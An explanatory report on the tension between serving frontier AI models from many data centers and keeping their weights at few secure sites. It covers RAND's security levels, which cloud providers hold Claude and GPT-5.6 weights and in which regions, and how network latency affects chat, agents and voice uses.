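# Serving frontier AI models worldwide versus keeping their weights at few sites

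## Why does running a model in more places put its weights at more risk?

A large AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they pass enormous quantities of text through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the output becomes useful. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it requires the weights.

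The companies with the most capable models mostly keep their weights private. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model runs only on servers that the provider controls, and customers send in data and get an answer back. Such models are called closed, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The security of a closed model therefore depends largely on who can reach the file that holds its weights, and a company that sells answers worldwide has commercial reasons to put that file at many sites.

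### Why every group of chips holds the whole model

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chips multiply numbers representing the text so far by the model's weights, layer after layer, until they have a probability for every possible next token. Fetching the weights from elsewhere for each token would be too slow, so the chips keep them in their own fast memory.

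Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a useful example because its design is public. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them to produce each token. It divides most of its weights into 896 blocks ("experts") and uses 16 of them at a time. The next token may need a different 16, so the chips have to keep all 896 ready.

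No single chip has room for that. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used open-source program for running models, reports that K3 "can barely fit" in one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and that it needs at least 16 of Nvidia's older B200 chips. Each chip holds a slice of the model, and the chips swap partial results at every layer. vLLM produces 118 tokens a second for a single user before applying a further speed-up technique, so each of K3's 93 layers has about a tenth of a millisecond per token. Light in optical fibre travels about 20 kilometres in that time. Chips that split up the work of every layer therefore have to sit close together, normally in the same room.

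A replica is a group of chips that together hold one complete loaded copy of a model. NVIDIA's deployment guide for K3 sets up 16 chips as two replicas of eight. A larger recipe in the same guide uses 24 chips, eight to process the customer's prompt and 16 to generate the answer, so one small installation holds three full copies of the weights. A site with 10,000 such chips, all serving K3 in groups of eight, would hold 1,250 loaded copies and at least one stored file of the weights. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has its customers upload the weights to its storage first, and its system then starts and stops replicas as demand changes.

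### The size of a copy

The size of a copy in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each come to 1 terabyte. Developers often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, at some risk to quality. Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights in mind, so by this formula its 2.8 trillion parameters come to 1.4 terabytes.

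The real file is a little bigger than the formula predicts, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists several parts of K3 that Moonshot left out of the 4-bit compression. If those parts use 16 bits, they could account for the gap while making up no more than about 4 percent of the parameters. The formula also gives too low a figure for K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model of about a trillion parameters. It predicts 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, while Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* gives roughly 594. So the formula is best read as a minimum.

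OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their flagship models. K3 is a reasonable stand-in, since in mid-July 2026 the Atlantic Council reported that it ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index, behind Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6. The closed models could still be several times larger or smaller than K3.

A file of 1.56 terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. That is inconvenient for a thief, and RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because several terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a stolen document.

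### Why one stolen copy is enough

Every copy of the weights is identical, so a thief needs only one. RAND lists two other things the thief needs to run the model: its architecture, which is the plan of how the calculations fit together, and computing power for inference. An attacker may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. K3, for example, runs on eight chips in one server with free software, a setup that is out of reach for a teenager but easy for a government to get. Reproducing a model from scratch would mean paying for training, and RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

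The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A company that serves its model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's server.

The company also cannot get stolen weights back. By 2024, RAND already counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that Mistral deliberately released another model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that passes pieces of a file directly between users so that no one party can control it. A thief could spread a stolen model the same way. Copies also multiply quickly through ordinary channels. Willison found seven companies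 already selling access to Moonshot's K3 on the day its weights came out. Moonshot's licence requires larger companies to sign an agreement before they sell access to the model, but it would not stop someone willing to ignore it.

The theft of a model's weights has no full remedy, though a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. This is less reassuring if the model can help somebody build a weapon, because it can still do so after its successor comes out.

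Weights are a discrete digital object, which helps the defender because a company can decide where to keep them and, to a large extent, in how many places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, contrasts them with the research know-how behind a model, which is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

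Encryption helps protect weights in storage or moving over a network, and RAND expects it even at modest levels of security. But on ordinary hardware, a machine that answers requests has to decrypt the weights into its memory, because its chips calculate with the actual numbers. It also has to stay connected to the outside world to receive requests, whereas a backup could be kept in a vault with no network. Serving copies are therefore unusually hard to protect.

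### Five things "number of copies" can mean

People who argue about how many copies of a model exist often count different things, such as replicas, serving sites, regions, operators, or people with access. These counts can differ by a factor of thousands for the same model, and each matters for a different kind of theft.

One more replica in a hall that already holds many adds very little risk overall, because it shares the same guards, network and administrators. Replicas matter more for attacks on individual machines. RAND mentions LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024 that could let a malicious program read data left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights. More machines also mean more parts to repair and throw away, and RAND found multiple examples of companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data.

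A serving site is one physical facility whose machines hold the weights and answer requests. The number of sites matters for attacks that need physical access, such as burglary, a cleaner with a USB stick or a bribed technician. RAND's examples include a Chicago data facility where attackers incapacitated a guard and carried off server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. Every site also has its own network connections, through which an attacker who has broken in electronically might copy the weights out. Each new site therefore adds entrances and connections to protect, and a thief can choose the least secure site.

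Cloud companies prefer to talk about regions, which are named geographic areas usually made up of several data centers. Counting regions understates the number of buildings, but it is more useful for judging a different danger, that a government will use its power over facilities on its own soil. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home. Three sites in three countries therefore expose the weights to more such governments than ten sites in one country do.

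The operator is the company that physically controls a site. It may not be the model's developer, since much frontier AI runs in data centers that belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A theft through the operator's staff, suppliers or administrative systems could reach more than one of its sites. In the Storm-0558 attack, for example, intruders obtained a single cryptographic key that let them forge Microsoft login tokens and get into the accounts of dozens of organisations. A second site with the same operator therefore probably adds less risk of this kind than a first site with a new operator.

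Weights are also at risk from the people who have access to them, through bribery, blackmail, carelessness or disloyalty. The number of these people depends only loosely on the number of sites. A company could run its model in fifty buildings and give almost nobody access to the weights, or keep it in one building where half the research staff can copy them. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND itself calls reducing the number of authorised people a critical part of the defence against insiders. It says the same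 of software that lets staff work with the model but makes the weights hard to copy, and adds that such software can make the trade-off between security and productivity much less severe.

One kind of theft does not depend on any of the five counts, so closing data centers would not help prevent it. An attacker with an ordinary customer account can send a model huge numbers of questions and train an imitation on the answers, or try to deduce the weights mathematically. Researchers have used the second method to recover one component of several OpenAI models. The experts' views on whether anybody could extract a whole model this way ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible."

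### Who the thieves are: RAND's five levels

How much this matters depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND's report, based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published attacks, identifies 38 distinct ways of stealing weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to tampered equipment, armed break-ins and planted employees. It sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the group that a system at that level can probably keep out. Company policies and a recent draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have adopted the idea or the terms.

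| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and untargeted mass attacks | not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
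| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations that they care about most | 8 |

The last column counts the defences an attacker would have to defeat one after another, on the assumption that some will fail. It gives a rough idea of how steeply the demands on the defender rise. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably feasible only for the state-level attackers in the top two levels, so only a company defending against states needs to guard against them.

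RAND intended the levels as a rough guide, not a certificate. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would already stop everybody, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

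Strong security at a company's main site does not protect a copy of the weights kept at a less secure site, because an attacker will target that copy instead. This is why RAND advises companies to gather their copies into a limited number of monitored systems.

### The conflict

A company with customers on several continents has good reasons to serve its model from many places. Some customers want quick answers, and some want their data to stay in their own country, sometimes because the law requires it. The chips to serve them all may only be available in scattered data centers that other companies own. Competent security at each site may well be enough to protect the weights from amateurs and ordinary criminals. Protecting them from states is much harder, because every additional site needs the same costly layers of defence and equally trustworthy staff, and a state can steal the weights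 if security fails at any one site. The more a company fears theft by a state, the fewer sites it should want, even though having more sites would help it sell to more customers.

A company can respond in three broad ways, which it could combine. It can try to protect every copy of the weights, mainly with confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data and weights encrypted outside the chip so that the machine's operator cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. The company can also serve its most capable model from a few very secure sites and route requests there. Or it can serve only smaller models widely, such as distilled models trained to imitate a larger one, without distributing the weights of its largest model.

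## Where are frontier models served from today?

A business can buy access to Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Each sells the same model, but it runs on different machines. Sometimes the cloud company keeps a copy of the weights in its own data centers and runs the model itself. In other cases it only checks the customer's login and sends the bill, while Anthropic's systems answer the request. The number of companies that sell a model is therefore a poor guide to how many hold its weights.

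In cloud documentation, to "operate" a service usually means to run the serving software and handle customers' data, but not necessarily to control the building. Anthropic runs the software for some of its services on machines in Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers, so both who runs the software and who controls the building need checking for each route.

### The developer's own service

Developers serve frontier models most directly through their own products, which may be apps such as ChatGPT or APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests. The developer runs the serving software and decides where the weights go, but it often rents the machines. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of Microsoft's AI computing capacity goes to OpenAI under long-term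 contracts. The report doesn't separate training from inference, so it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT runs in Microsoft's buildings. It does show that a developer's own service can depend heavily on another company, which controls the hardware and physical access to it even if only the developer's staff can log in.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives customers access to models from several developers through one AWS account. Amazon keeps the weights, including those of Anthropic's Claude models, on its own machines. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates Bedrock entirely on infrastructure it controls. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run inference, according to its *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

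Amazon likewise tells customers that inference for OpenAI's models on Bedrock runs on AWS infrastructure. In many cases Amazon also designed the chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote AWS's chief executive, who claimed in November 2025 that the company's Trainium chips handled more than half of Bedrock's token usage.

Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock, while AWS sends the invoice and, according to these analysts, takes a fee for the machines plus a share of the revenue. They write that AWS should ideally run the model with no access to the weights, or very limited access. Hardware protection against Amazon's staff could help meet that goal, but the weights would still be in Amazon's buildings.

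### Google Cloud

Google sells Claude through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Anthropic's documentation for this platform is titled *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, and Google Cloud describes a serving layer that sends requests to its own computing clusters in different regions. So Google, like Amazon, holds copies of another company's weights.

Google's customers can send requests to three kinds of address. A regional address, such as europe-west1, keeps prompts and answers inside a specific geographical boundary. A multi-region address keeps them inside the US or the EU, and a global address lets Google choose where to process them. Google has to run the model inside a region to keep its promise about that region's address, so each regional address is good evidence of at least one copy of the model there, while a global address is not evidence of a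 copy in any particular place.

Google develops Gemini and sells it through its own cloud, which may put the weights in more buildings but doesn't give them to another company.

### Selling a model without holding it

Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, is the clearest case of a cloud selling a model without running it. As late as June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* described a preview in which Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft's cloud, Azure, provided only billing and access. These sales put no copy of the model on Microsoft's machines.

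That changed for some models when Anthropic introduced a second option that runs on Azure machines, starting with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (*Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*). Anthropic still operates the inference, but the weights are now in Microsoft's data centers. The older option remains, and Anthropic uses it for every model in its Fable and Mythos lines, which are its most capable. Only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure. Microsoft can therefore sell Fable 5 to an Azure customer without a copy of the model on Azure for that purpose.

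This could change too, since Anthropic says it eventually wants to offer the same models on both options. Anthropic's statements cover only Claude. Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models for much longer and may have a different arrangement with OpenAI.

Amazon also resells a service that Anthropic runs. Claude Platform on AWS, launched on 11 May 2026, lets customers log in and pay through Amazon, while Anthropic processes their data outside the AWS security boundary (AWS, 2026). Amazon already sold Claude through Bedrock, which AWS says it operates itself.

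Whether this route adds a copy of the weights in Amazon's buildings depends on when the customer set up their workspace. Anthropic warns that it might run requests from workspaces set up before 18 September 2026 outside AWS, but it uses AWS infrastructure for newer ones. It also keeps the capacity for this service separate from Bedrock and its own API, so the three services probably run on separate replicas, even if some are in the same building.

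| Route | Who runs the serving software | Whose machines hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer's or a landlord's |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Amazon's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's for workspaces created since 18 September 2026, possibly others' for older ones |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google's |
| Claude on Foundry, Azure option | Anthropic | Microsoft's |
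| Claude on Foundry, Anthropic option | Anthropic | Those of Anthropic's own infrastructure |

In the last row, "Anthropic infrastructure" can include rented machines, so this option does not guarantee that Anthropic controls the building. It does mean that Microsoft sells access to the model without getting a copy to run. More customers may still mean more replicas, but these can go into data halls that already hold the model.

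### How Bedrock moves a request between regions

Cloud companies advertise long lists of regions where customers can use a model, but the model often runs in a different region from the customer's. AWS calls this feature cross-region inference: a request made in one region is processed in another. On 17 August 2026, AWS extended it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna (*Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). Dickens, an OpenAI employee, calls cross-region inference "primarily a capacity mechanism" in *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS post he co-wrote.

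A request from a customer in Germany might go through these steps:

1. The customer's software contacts AWS in Frankfurt. It names an inference profile, which is a label that combines a model with the set of regions that may run it. The global profile for Sol is "global.openai.gpt-5.6-sol".
2. AWS checks the customer's permissions. A geographic profile, such as the one for the US, requires the customer to allow every region in the set, and AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns that the request fails if the customer's rules block even one. For the global profile, the permission names no particular destination.
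3. Bedrock picks a destination region, based on which regions have free capacity at that moment.
4. Machines in the destination region run the model and produce the answer.
5. The answer goes back to the customer. AWS logs the request in Frankfurt, and one field of the log names the region that did the work.

Only the fourth step needs the weights. Frankfurt needs a network connection and software to check permissions, but it could do its part without AI chips.

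### How many regions hold GPT-5.6?

AWS's August post describes GPT-5.6 as available in more than 25 regions and lists 28 where customers can call the global profile. AWS's later model card, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists 32, from Cape Town to São Paulo. These are all source regions, where customers can send requests, so the increase doesn't imply that four more regions received the weights.

The US profile is more informative, because AWS names the destinations:

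| Where the request enters | Where AWS may process it |
|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon | Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon |
| Northern California | The same three, or Northern California |
| Central Canada | The same three, or Central Canada |
| Calgary | The same three, or Calgary |

Each request can be routed to one of three or four regions, but the table lists six in total, two of them in Canada despite the profile's name. A customer in Virginia who looked only at their own routing would count three of the six.

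A region needs its own copy of the weights to serve requests promptly, because fetching a file the size of Kimi K3's from another region would take Bedrock about two minutes even at 100 gigabits per second. So if AWS uses all six destination regions listed for Sol, all six hold the weights. But the list only shows where AWS may process a request. AWS could leave one of these regions without a copy for a while and route requests to the others, and most customers would never notice.

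The evidence is stronger for Northern Virginia and Ohio, because AWS also offers Sol there for in-region inference. With this option, Bedrock must process each request in the region that receives it.

It is much less clear which regions serve the global profile. According to the August announcement, AWS serves global requests from any commercial region "where the model is available," and Dickens likewise refers to the regions where the model is deployed. AWS's general guide to inference profiles instead gives the destinations as all commercial regions, which, taken literally, would put every model with a global profile in every commercial region. The narrower wording more plausibly describes GPT-5.6, since it is specific to that family. But AWS doesn't say which regions it covers, so Sol's weights could be in six regions or several times as many.

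A model can be available in a region without running there. AWS's *Accessing OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock from Australia with global cross-Region inference* explains that customers can send requests to Sydney or Melbourne, and that Bedrock then routes them for processing to a supported commercial region, which may be outside Australia. AWS charges less for this global routing. Sol costs $4.00 per million input tokens through the global profile and $4.40 through the US profile or a single region.

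Terra and Luna are available in more named regions than Sol. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced on 18 August an Indian profile for these two models only, with processing in regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. On 24 August, AWS added them to two regions that it reserves for US government work. The US profile routes all three models to the same six regions, so Terra and Luna have at least ten named regions in total.

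A customer could send thousands of requests through Bedrock's global profile, from many source regions and at different times of day, and count the different destination regions recorded in the logs. This would be better evidence than an availability list, but it would give only a minimum, because Bedrock chooses regions by free capacity and might never pick some that hold the weights.

### What AWS's listings of Claude Fable 5 show

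The regions where a model is available can change within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the next day Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Claude, found it listed as active on Amazon Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. US export controls then stopped the service for almost three weeks. When it resumed on 1 July, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) checked region by region, using an AWS command that lists the models on offer, and found Fable 5 in five: Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo.

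Between the two lists, AWS added four regions and dropped Stockholm, going from two regions to five. The listing doesn't show whether AWS also deleted the weights in Stockholm. It may have kept them there in storage, or kept running the model there for requests from elsewhere.

The first list may also have been too short. AWS's model card from about the same date, *Claude Fable 5*, listed in-region inference in the same two regions, which is good evidence that both held the weights. It also listed a US profile that customers could call from six regions and a European one that they could call from eight. AWS may have served all fourteen from Northern Virginia and Stockholm, or it may have had copies of the weights in other regions where it did not yet offer in-region inference. Classmethod didn't check in June where the US profile sent requests.

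It checked them in July and found Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, which supports the listing for three of the five regions. For Ireland and Tokyo, the only evidence is the word "active." When Classmethod's tester tried the global profile from Tokyo, AWS returned an error about data retention settings, which doesn't show whether the weights were in Tokyo. The global profile also failed from Northern Virginia, for reasons the tester could not identify. Only the US profile, called from Northern Virginia, worked.

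By 26 July the card had changed again. AWS now offered in-region inference only in Northern Virginia, the European profile had disappeared, and customers could call the global profile from 33 regions. Within the same month, AWS's own systems therefore gave some basis for describing Fable 5 on Bedrock as available in 33 regions, from which customers could call it, in five, which a catalogue listed, or in one, the only region where AWS promised to keep the whole job.

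The listing is most useful as evidence of AWS's intentions. An "active" entry shows that AWS has set up the model as a product in that region, which makes a copy there more likely, but it doesn't show whether any replica is running or how many buildings are involved. A missing entry is even weaker evidence that no copy is there, because a company may store a model in a region before selling it there.

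OpenAI's models also started in few places. When AWS made two of them generally available in June 2026, it offered GPT-5.5 only in Ohio and GPT-5.4 in Ohio and Oregon. AWS promised that all processing would stay in the region the customer selected, so the regions where customers could select each model were also the regions that ran it. This changed with GPT-5.6, when AWS introduced cross-region inference.

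### Government clouds and customers' own buildings

Frontier models are also served outside commercial cloud regions. AWS GovCloud is a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government agencies and regulated industries, with one region in the eastern US and one in the west. AWS made GPT-5.4 available in the western region on 3 June 2026 and promised that customers' data would stay inside GovCloud (AWS, 2026). On 24 August, it made GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna available in both regions (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Keeping the data inside GovCloud requires running the models there, so these copies are additional to those in the global profile for commercial customers.

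Neither the August GovCloud launch nor the Indian launch a week earlier included Sol. In both cases, the smaller models went to the more restricted location. This is equally consistent with a policy of holding back the best model, a shortage of chips, or customers mostly wanting the cheaper models.

Government requirements also affect which company runs the machines. Anthropic advises organisations that need certain US government approvals to use Bedrock rather than Anthropic's own platform on AWS. These approvals include FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified information. Anthropic answers requests for Fable 5 on Foundry itself, which avoids giving the cloud provider a copy of the model, but it can't do this for customers who need these approvals.

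None of these approvals covers secret information, which has to stay on separate classified networks. Requests containing it can't be sent to a commercial data center, so a model that handles it has to be installed inside such a network. A national laboratory or company that wants to use a closed model on machines with no outside connection also needs its own copy. Each of these installations adds a site, and often a new operator. The site may be very well guarded, but the developer can't monitor that copy as closely as one in its own service, and lists of commercial regions don't include the site.

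### What the companies keep to themselves

AWS publishes source regions, some destination regions, prices and usage limits, but its model cards and routing tables don't list the number of data centers that hold a model or the number of replicas. Anthropic documents which company runs each service, but not how many sites the service runs from. Google names the regions that customers can choose, but not the data centers within them.

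These gaps greatly affect any estimate. AWS builds each region from at least three separate groups of data centers, so Sol could be served from six buildings or several dozen across its six named regions. The number of replicas is even more uncertain because it depends on how many chips AWS devotes to the model in each region, which it can change from hour to hour.

The number of operators is easier to establish. At least three companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) run Claude models, and Anthropic may rent data centers from others for its own service. Fable 5 probably has fewer operators, because Microsoft sells it without running it on Azure.

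Companies have a sensible reason not to publish a full list of the buildings that hold model weights, since it would help a thief choose a target. But without that list, outsiders can't check whether a developer has followed RAND's advice to gather its copies of the weights into a limited number of monitored systems.

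## Does a fast answer require a copy of the model near the user?

A customer in Frankfurt who uses Bedrock's global profile may get an answer from chips on another continent. The distance adds a fraction of a second, which hardly matters if the answer takes ten seconds to write. But the delay matters a lot in a spoken conversation, and it adds up when software calls the model many times in a row.

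### How long a request spends travelling

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 150 milliseconds to reach a machine 15,000 kilometres away and return (the round-trip time). Real connections take longer because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

Singapore and Virginia are about 15,500 kilometres apart, which gives a minimum round-trip time of 155 milliseconds. Microsoft reported a median of 223 milliseconds between its cloud regions in the two places for the 30 days to 29 June 2025.

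| From | To Virginia | To the nearest of Virginia, Paris and Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| London | 79 ms | 11 ms |
| São Paulo | 119 ms | 119 ms |
| Sydney | 201 ms | 104 ms |
| Johannesburg | 219 ms | 160 ms |
| Singapore | 223 ms | 73 ms |
| Pune, India | 241 ms | 127 ms |

A single site in Virginia is within 241 milliseconds of every other region for which Microsoft gives a figure. Adding sites in Paris and Tokyo cuts the longest trip to 160 milliseconds. More sites would soon add little, at least in Europe, where all of Microsoft's other regions are within 42 milliseconds of Paris.

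These figures cover trips between data centers, and the user's own connection adds to them. *Speculation at a Distance* (Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati, 2026) cites studies that measured round trips of about 25 milliseconds on 4G phones and 37 to 150 milliseconds on 5G, depending on the operator and the location. Someone with a poor phone signal next door to a data center can wait longer than someone with a good connection across the Atlantic.

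### Where the rest of the wait comes from

Once the request arrives, it may have to queue for a free replica. The chips then process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. Many current models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Finally, the model generates the answer one token at a time. The time to first token, the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, covers everything up to this last stage.

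Queueing can delay a request more than crossing an ocean does. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent very short prompts from seven AWS regions to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in six regions, 40 times every 15 minutes for three days. They ran the experiment in August 2025 and repeated it in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 measurements. The median wait grew with distance, but the wait that only one request in twenty exceeded could be shorter when requests from London, Northern Virginia or Oregon went to another continent.

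In the second run, Martin and Dogar also timed the network connections and found them stable, so they blame queues inside the data centers, though they could not look inside Bedrock to confirm this. Claude 3 Haiku is a small, old model, and the queues for a 2026 flagship could be longer or shorter. Even so, the finding suggests that the nearest copy may not give the fastest answer, because a nearby copy on overloaded chips can be slower than a distant one on idle chips.

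The time needed to read a prompt depends on its length and on the chip. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports about 300 milliseconds for 512 tokens, using a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) on one of Nvidia's cheaper chips. It notes that a server often processes a web page or search query in only tens of milliseconds, so sending the request across the world for up to 200 milliseconds makes little sense. It contrasts this with requests to a language model, which often take seconds or tens of seconds, so the trip is a small part of the total.

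Hidden reasoning can take far longer than all of this. At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds, and at the 118 tokens a second that vLLM's engineers got from Kimi K3 for a single user, they still take more than eight.

Distance delays every token by the same 200 milliseconds, so it does not change the rate at which they arrive. The server sends each token as soon as it is ready and starts on the next without waiting for a reply from the user's device.

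### Three uses, with 200 milliseconds of added delay

A 500-token chat answer takes 10 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. Moving the model far enough away to add 200 milliseconds makes that 2 percent longer, and the reader is still reading the first sentence when most of the text arrives. If the model reasons for 20 seconds before answering, the extra delay is about 0.7 percent of the total time.

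An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in steps, such as reading a file, editing it and running a test. Suppose the agent runs on the user's laptop and makes 100 calls to the model, each of which needs the result of the one before. The 200-millisecond delay applies to every call, so the task takes 20 seconds longer. This matters more when the calls are short. If each call takes five seconds, the task goes from 500 seconds to 520, which users are unlikely to notice. If each takes half a second, it goes from 50 seconds to 70.

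Spoken conversation is the hard case for a distant model. Suppose a voice assistant has one second to respond before the pause gets awkward. It might need 300 milliseconds to detect that the user has stopped talking, 400 for the model to produce its first words and 150 to turn them into sound. The total is 850 milliseconds if the model is nearby and 1,050 if distance adds 200. A developer might be able to save that time in another step, but distance still takes up a fifth of the available second at every turn.

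The uses that need a nearby model are therefore those with very short answers and a person or machine waiting for each one. Besides speech, these include code suggestions that appear as a programmer types, characters in live games, and control of moving machines. A ten-token code suggestion takes 200 milliseconds to generate at 50 tokens a second, so another 200 milliseconds of network travel doubles the wait. Chat, search, document analysis, long-running agents and overnight batch work acceptably with a model on another continent.

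Latency is a reason to have a copy of the model on each of several continents, but not much of a reason to have one in every country. A voice service in Warsaw, for example, would lose only 29 milliseconds by using a model in Paris. Many jobs that need fast answers also don't need the developer's most capable model, and a smaller one nearby may be enough.

### Making fewer trips

Since software pays for distance every time it waits for a reply, the obvious remedy is to wait less often.

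Opening a secure web connection normally takes two round trips before the request can go out, one to establish the connection and one to agree on encryption. An agent that opens a new connection for each call therefore makes three round trips per call instead of one, and its 100 calls take 60 extra seconds instead of 20. Keeping one connection open avoids this delay. A server near the user also avoids it by handling the setup over a short distance and keeping its own permanent connection to the faraway model. Like the Frankfurt end of a Bedrock request, this server needs no copy of the weights.

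Round-trip time depends on the network route as well as the distance. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, rented the same kind of chip in Texas from two companies. One routed connections through Virginia, and the round trip took 200 to 400 milliseconds. The other connected directly, and the round trip took 80 to 100 milliseconds.

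The best way to reduce an agent's network delay is to run its tools beside the model. If the files and test software are in the same data center as the chips, the 100 calls stay inside the building, and the user waits for one long trip at the start and perhaps a few more to check on progress. This cuts the delay from 20 seconds to 0.2. It works less well when the agent has to operate the user's own screen or query a database that the customer won't move. The secure site also has to run code on customers' behalf, which makes it harder to protect than a site that only exchanges text.

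### Splitting a model over a long link

A more radical idea is to put part of the model near the user. Cunningham did this with Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, to keep customers' text away from the cloud company. The user's machine converts the text into numbers, runs the first two layers, and sends the result, about 8 kilobytes per token, to the cloud. The cloud runs the middle 28 layers. The user's machine then runs the last two and picks the next token.

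When a model is split between the user's machine and the cloud, every token needs a round trip between them. Cunningham measured 120 milliseconds per token, or about 8 tokens a second, over a link with a round trip of about 78 milliseconds. The network took 64 percent of the time, the user's machine 22 percent and the cloud 13 percent. The user's machine reached about 39 tokens a second when it ran the whole model alone. Cunningham estimates that a typical cloud service delivers 30 to 60. With a 200-millisecond round trip, the split model would produce about 4 tokens a second by the same arithmetic.

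Cunningham tried to speed this up with lookahead decoding, in which the model also tests short runs of words that turned up in its earlier calculations. Each trip then produced 1.2 tokens on average, and the best setting raised the speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens a second. Cunningham also reports 13 to 17 tokens a second with another provider and attributes the gain to a faster link. This explanation seems to conflict with the paper's figures, which list the second link at 80 to 100 milliseconds, no faster than the first.

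A developer could in principle use such a split to protect weights, by keeping a few layers at a secure site so that a thief anywhere else would get an incomplete model. Cunningham did not test this, and a thief with most of the layers might be able to train replacements for the rest. Even if it worked, 4 tokens a second would be an unappealing speed for a frontier model.

### Guessing nearby and checking far away

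In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes about as long as writing one token. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. The output is as good as if the large model had written all of it. Lyu and colleagues put the usual speedup at 1.5 to 3 times when both models run on the same hardware.

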